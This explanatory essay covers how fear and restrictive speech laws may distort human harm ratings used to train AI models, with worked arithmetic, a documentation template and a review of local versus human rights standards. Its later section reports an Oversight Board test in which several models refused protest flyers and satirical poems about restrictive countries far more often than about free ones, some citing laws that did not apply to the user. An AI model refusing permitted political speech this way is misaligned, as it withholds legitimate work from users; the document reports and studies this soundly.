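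Language can also create a gap. Davani and colleagues avoided translation by using English everywhere, but a reader may find an insult milder or stronger in a second language. English speakers in Vietnam or Egypt are also likely to be richer and better educated than others in their country. In a translated study, the word chosen for "harmful" may be stronger in one language than another. Having bilingual raters judge some items in one language and similar items in the other can help.

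People also use scales differently. Two raters may find a comment equally irritating, but one scores it 0 and the other 1. When Saakyan and colleagues looked for culturally sensitive items, they counted any score above 0 as unsafe on most of the scale-based datasets, so only the second rater's score would count as unsafe. In the severity study, they had to set the threshold at 3 because otherwise every item would have been unsafe. Analysts should compare the full distribution of scores and check whether one country's raters also give high scores to plainly harmless items. If they do, part of the gap between countries comes from how raters use the scale.

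The effects of how a company recruits its panel can look like a national difference. More than two-thirds of D3CODE's Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. Davani and colleagues suggest that China's low scores may come partly from this pool of raters.

DICES drew raters from two separate pools. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) measured disagreement as the average distance between two raters' answers to the same conversation.

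| Raters | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.045 | 0.082 |
| United States | 0.018 | 0.043 |

In each pool, Indian raters disagreed with each other more than American raters did. But Indians in the first pool disagreed about as much as Americans in the second, so comparing only those two groups would have shown almost no national difference. The difference between the pools was not statistically significant, and the second pool had only 12 people from each country.

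Some raters were also inconsistent. Nineteen took part in two rounds of the project four months apart, and 11 of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, one of them 3,199 times. If careless raters are more common in one country's panel, their random answers can create or hide a gap between countries. Repeating a few harmless items takes little extra work and helps estimate this noise, but repeating sensitive items may make raters suspicious.

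Finally, the guidelines may differ between countries, or raters in different countries may understand them differently. Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were weaker among these raters (test statistic 15.22) than among those without a definition (18.95), but they did not disappear.

Some projects deliberately count local legal risks as harm, as Choi and colleagues did in their benchmark. Their annotators had each lived in the relevant country for at least 15 years and could be expected to know these risks. An annotator in the Emirates who says that a joke could get its author into trouble is describing the law accurately, whatever she thinks of the joke. Her answer could differ from a Spanish annotator's because the laws differ, even if the two share the same values and neither conceals her views.

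### Work out how much concealment would close the gap

These checks rarely identify a single cause. An analyst can still ask how strong concealment would have to be to explain the gap.

Suppose 80% of raters in a restrictive jurisdiction say that a chatbot's reply about leaving a religion is harmful, compared with 50% in a freer country. The safe answer in the restrictive jurisdiction is "harmful", and for now the ratings in the freer country are assumed to be sincere. If the sensitivity bias is δ percentage points, the private gap is

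(80 − δ) − 50

The table shows the result for several values of δ. The last column gives the share of raters who privately see no harm in the reply but would have to say they do.

| Bias in points | Privately find the reply harmful | Remaining gap in points | Share of the others who must give a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30 | 0% |
| 14 | 66% | 16 | 41% |
| 28 | 52% | 2 | 58% |
| 30 | 50% | 0 | 60% |

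The figure of 14 is the average overstatement in surveys of support for authoritarian regimes, and 28 is twice that. The true figure for harm ratings could lie outside this range.

Misreporting could explain all of a 30-point gap only if, in every 100 raters, 30 of the 50 who privately saw no harm (60%) said otherwise. That rate is slightly above the highest implied by the political surveys discussed earlier. If those surveys are a fair guide, at least a small part of the gap probably reflects sincere differences.

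A smaller gap is much easier to explain away. If the reported figures were 60% and 50%, only 10 of the 50 would have to give a false answer, or 20%. In general, when a share r of raters report harm in the restrictive jurisdiction and a share s do so in the freer country, the rate needed to close the gap is

(r − s) / (1 − s)

The calculation should also allow for chance. With 120 raters in each country, the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. A bias of 14 points would leave a private gap of about 5 to 27 points, and a bias of 28 would leave a range that includes zero.

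Raters in the freer country may be hiding something too, as the Chileans did who understated their discomfort with gay people. Suppose 60% of them privately find the reply harmful but only 50% say so, because disapproval is unpopular there. Their bias is −10 points. With a bias of 14 in the restrictive jurisdiction, the private gap is only 66 − 60, or 6 points. The full formula subtracts the difference between the two biases:

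private gap = reported gap − (δ_A − δ_B)

where A is the restrictive jurisdiction and B the freer country. If the safe answer in A is "not harmful", as it may be for government propaganda, δ_A is negative and the private gap is wider than the reported one. With a bias of −14 in A and none in B, the 30-point gap becomes 44.

The same reasoning applies to scores on a scale. In D3CODE, the average gap between the African-Islamic zone and English-speaking countries was 0.30 points. If every false answer raised a score by two points, false answers in 15% of ratings would produce the whole gap. If raters concealed their views only on the 40% of comments that mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, about 38% of the ratings on those comments would have to be false. Both rates are possible, so the size of the gap doesn't rule out concealment. The similar gaps for Latin America and for emigrants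 in DIVE are better reasons to doubt that fear explains most of the gap.

Researchers who publish a comparison can give the closing rate next to the gap for each sensitive item. For the item about leaving a religion, they could write that ratings differed by 30 points, and that the gap would disappear if 60% of the raters who privately saw no harm had reported harm. A reader who knows the country can then judge whether that much concealment is believable.

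## Decide what the ratings are to stand for before a model is trained on them

When a rater misstates her opinion out of fear, her answer may still be an accurate record of what people in her country dare to say. Before training a model on ratings from a restrictive jurisdiction, a developer therefore needs to decide whether the labels should stand for what people privately think is harmful, what they can say openly, or what the law forbids.

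Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a project has to ask whether its raters' answers are real preferences before it works out how to combine them. In two datasets of human feedback on AI, leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. But this filter would miss raters who give the safe answer every time out of fear, because their answers are consistent.

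### One reply with three labels

Suppose raters who live in Kenya rate the chatbot's kind advice to a young man who says he is gay. The shares below are invented and match those in the earlier example.

| What the label stands for | The question to ask | Who can answer it | The label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinion | Do you personally find this reply harmful? | Raters who feel free to answer | 40% say yes, so "not harmful" by majority |
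| Open speech | Would people here call this reply harmful if others could learn their answer? | Anyone who knows the place well | 55% would, so "harmful" by majority |
| Law | Is it an offence to give this advice? | A lawyer | No, because section 162 punishes sexual acts |

Private opinion and the law both favour the reply here, but for unrelated reasons. In a country that bans promoting homosexuality, the legal label would probably change even if private opinion were the same.

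If the project asks only for personal opinions but fear raises the result to 55%, the figure overstates private disapproval. It may still be about right as a measure of open speech, since the frightened raters would probably give the same answer in front of a colleague or an official. That depends on whom they fear. A rater who trusts the platform but fears her neighbours may answer more freely at work than she would speak around them, and her rating would then overstate how openly people speak in her country.

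The labels also suit different uses. If a user in Nairobi wants help with a speech about gay rights, a chatbot trained on labels of what people can say openly there can warn him that the speech may get him into trouble. It should warn him rather than refuse, because he may accept the risk or be writing only for himself. If the developer trains the chatbot to treat the same labels as a measure of harm, it may also withhold kind advice from a teenager in Canada.

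### Follow local ratings

Supporters of local ratings object to a few Western companies deciding what counts as harm for everyone. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that a global system built on a single moral doctrine would reproduce cultural hegemony at scale. Local people also notice harms that outsiders miss. Saakyan and colleagues give the example of an angry comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expression values found it harmful, but none of the eight from countries with secular, self-expression values did.

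*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built a training dataset of about 500,000 examples from local values. It used a face-toface survey, taking 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, including China and Russia. Language models turned each respondent's answers about how people should behave into questions a user might ask a chatbot, each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

The researchers then trained a small language model separately for each of five countries, which brought its answers 16% to 28% closer to the countries' cultural profiles from a different study. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan picked its replies over the original model's as more typical of their country with a probability of 0.66. Agarwal and colleagues asked what was typical because their evaluators didn't represent the whole population. But as when raters are asked about their neighbours, the answers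 are probably closer to what people say openly than to what they privately think.

The method could also amplify insincere answers. The researchers told the language models to take sides and to write five scenarios from each respondent's answers to a group of related questions. If a respondent gave an interviewer the safe answer, the dataset would contain five confident arguments for a view she didn't hold. The researchers checked that their examples preserved the differences between countries in the survey, but this doesn't show that the survey answers were sincere. They also couldn't recruit enough evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, the two of the five countries that punish sex between men.

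Local ratings serve a persecuted minority badly. Suppose five of 100 Kenyan raters are gay. If they answer honestly, the other 95 still decide the label. If fear makes them press "Yes, harmful", they add to the majority against them, and a developer who looks at their ratings separately will conclude that gay raters agree with everyone else. Giving their answers more weight would only amplify the false ones, and would require the project to record who is gay.

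The problem remains even if the majority is sincere. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that where most people reject homosexuality, a chatbot must either accommodate that view, for example by treating same-sex attraction as an illness, or override the majority. They see no neutral option. They would still let chatbots adapt to local values on questions such as how much a person owes to family or how directly to speak. The case for local ratings is strong on such questions.

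### Hold to human rights standards

A human rights standard is useful because it doesn't depend on which raters felt free to answer. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, argues for applying one to AI in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The board relies on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. The UN Human Rights Committee considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with that treaty. Under UN principles for business, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local requirements conflict with them. By this standard, a poem mocking the president is acceptable even if 90% of raters call it harmful, but a call to attack him is not.

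Critics can reply that the standard isn't universal, since China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. *Positive Alignment* accepts that some traditions put collective stability or the authority of institutions above individual liberty. It concludes that designers must make a moral choice when values are fundamentally opposed, and that they should choose values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism. A more practical objection is that human rights law doesn't settle most ordinary items, such as whether a joke is cruel or whether a reply to a worried patient is too blunt.

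Kazeev and Phan propose a different minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. They answer the charge that this list is Western by arguing that developers can check each item against something other than opinion, such as facts or outcomes. But the list protects the young man in Kenya only indirectly. It stops a chatbot from telling him that he is ill, because that is false, but it contains no right to equal treatment. They define lawfulness as predictable rules that apply to everyone, and they don't claim that every statute is just. This leaves open what a chatbot should do when a state predictably enforces an unjust law.

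For the persecuted minority, human rights standards work best, since they protect gay users even if no gay rater can safely speak. But a project can't tell from these standards whether particular advice is safe. A reply that urges the young man to tell his parents tonight respects his rights but could get him beaten. Local people are much better placed to judge that danger, and a project can ask them about it without asking whether they approve of him.

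### Keep the law in a separate rule

A developer can also record legal restrictions country by country and apply each one only to the users it covers. The main advantage is that the law is easier to check than opinion. A lawyer can look it up and note the date of the answer, and when parliament repeals an offence, the developer can delete the rule. Removing a restriction that the model has learned from thousands of harm ratings may require retraining. Social media companies already block some posts only in the country whose law requires it, which the Oversight Board considers less restrictive than removing them everywhere.

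Similarly, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, does not let the adaptation of a product to a country override the more important rules, except to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) adds that local versions of ChatGPT may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires the company to leave something out, it will say in the reply what kind of information is missing and why.

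Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, gives the example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks local law. The article also describes a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, which the country hopes will follow the monarchy's political line, according to someone who worked on it. A separate legal rule could be stretched to cover that line, but a political line isn't a law, so a developer that wanted to keep the categories apart would have to record it as a government request.

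Kazeev and Phan would have a company comply with a legal duty to omit something, but only on the narrowest reading of the law and with a notice to users. If the law bans the notice, they think the company should publish a general description of the restrictions it applies in that country. But if the law requires the chatbot to state a falsehood, they think it should decline to discuss the subject, provided the law permits silence. If it doesn't, the company has to obey or leave the market.

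The young man learns from a notice that the silence comes from the law and not from everyone around him, which he wouldn't learn from a biased harm label. But he still gets no advice, and his question may leave a record. A separate rule also doesn't determine the harm label, and raters may be just as afraid when they answer the harm question. Asking them separately whether something is illegal might help, because they could then report the legal danger without calling the reply harmful, but nobody seems to have tested this.

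Local ratings are a good basis for the harm label when raters can answer safely. When some raters can't, as with replies about gay life in Kenya, the developer should base the label on a human rights standard and admit that it may be overriding a sincere majority. Legal restrictions belong in a separate rule in both cases.

### Restrictions that spread beyond their borders

Some models already behave as if restrictive speech laws applied abroad. In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from six companies. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place the researchers named four targets, such as the head of state or the government, and gave every model seven requests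 about each target, five times over. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address and collected 13,524 responses.

Two of the seven requests were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem). On average, models refused 34% of these requests about restrictive places and 14% about permissive ones, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
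|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the user appeared to be in Australia. The board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behaviour. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so some models may be reacting to politically sensitive subjects in general rather than to legal restrictions.

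Another result shows how easily danger and harm are confused. The researchers asked whether there were good reasons to protest against various leaders and institutions. Among the responses that said no, 57% of the 232 about restrictive places mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 about permissive places. Risk is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't mean a government has given people nothing to protest about.

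In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, writing as a board member, says the board doesn't know exactly why the refusals differ. Possible causes include training text, safety training and deliberate restrictions. The study examined only the models' outputs, so it can't show whether raters influenced them.

The evidence about training text is stronger. *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in 2026, reports six connected studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues. They first compared a public collection of Chinese training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the documents in the collection shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media,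 which suggests that their training data included those phrases.

The researchers then trained versions of a small open model further on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Because the versions differed in their training text and not in who had rated their answers, the shift didn't require biased ratings.

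Waight and colleagues looked for the same influence in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who saw both answers in one language, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. The pattern also held for real users' questions. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly there, models gave more favourable answers in that language where the press was less free. The cross-country result is a correlation, and the researchers don't know how closely their training experiment resembles what companies do.

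Neither study traces its effect to raters. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that neither shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies. A developer who finds that a model avoids criticising a government therefore can't conclude that frightened raters taught it to. The developer could test this by training one copy of the model on all the local ratings and another without the ratings of sensitive items, then comparing how often each refuses. Even then, a difference would show only that the ratings affected the model, not that the raters were afraid, since they might have sincerely disapproved of the criticism.

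### State in the documentation what the label means

Someone who downloads a dataset can't tell from a column headed "harmful" what the raters had in mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can systematically change what raters reward, and that the same distortion may affect many raters. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people prefer.) Fear of a law that applies to all the raters could easily have this effect, and recruiting more raters under the same law wouldn't average it out. The dataset's documentation therefore needs to describe the conditions the raters worked under as well as how many there were.

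The table shows what a project in Kenya might write. All the details of the project are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the label | Raters' own opinion of harm; not the law, and not what people can say in public |
| Question | "Do you personally find this reply harmful?", in English and Swahili |
| Who could see the answers | The supervisor for one week, and the client under a code; a court could order disclosure |
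| Relevant law | Penal Code, section 162, checked in November 2026 |
| Sensitive items | 40 of 600 replies concern gay life; the safe answer is "Yes, harmful" |
| Test for concealment | None, so the raters' sincerity on these 40 items is unknown |
| Changes to labels | The developer replaced 12 majority labels on human rights grounds and kept the original counts |
| Unsuitable uses | Estimating private opinion of gay life in Kenya; deciding what a chatbot refuses in other countries |

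A project that collects more than one kind of judgment should keep them in separate columns. Once it merges "illegal", "risky to say" and "harmful" into a single "unsafe" label, later users can't separate them. The entry on changes matters because a label that the developer has replaced reflects the developer's standard, so a researcher comparing countries should use the original counts.

The same information should accompany any model trained on the ratings. The Oversight Board wants companies to describe their approach to safety in standard documents for business customers, and to tell users when a law or government pressure has affected a reply. A company can do this accurately only if it knows which of its labels stand for legal restrictions.

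Older datasets often have no record of what their ratings were meant to stand for, and the wording of the question may be the only clue. If raters were asked whether a reply broke a policy, the label reflects the policy as they understood it. If they were asked whether the reply was harmful, in a place where one answer was risky, the most accurate description of the label is "harm as reported under local conditions". A developer that needs raters' private opinions should leave the sensitive items out of training until it has better evidence of what the raters thought.
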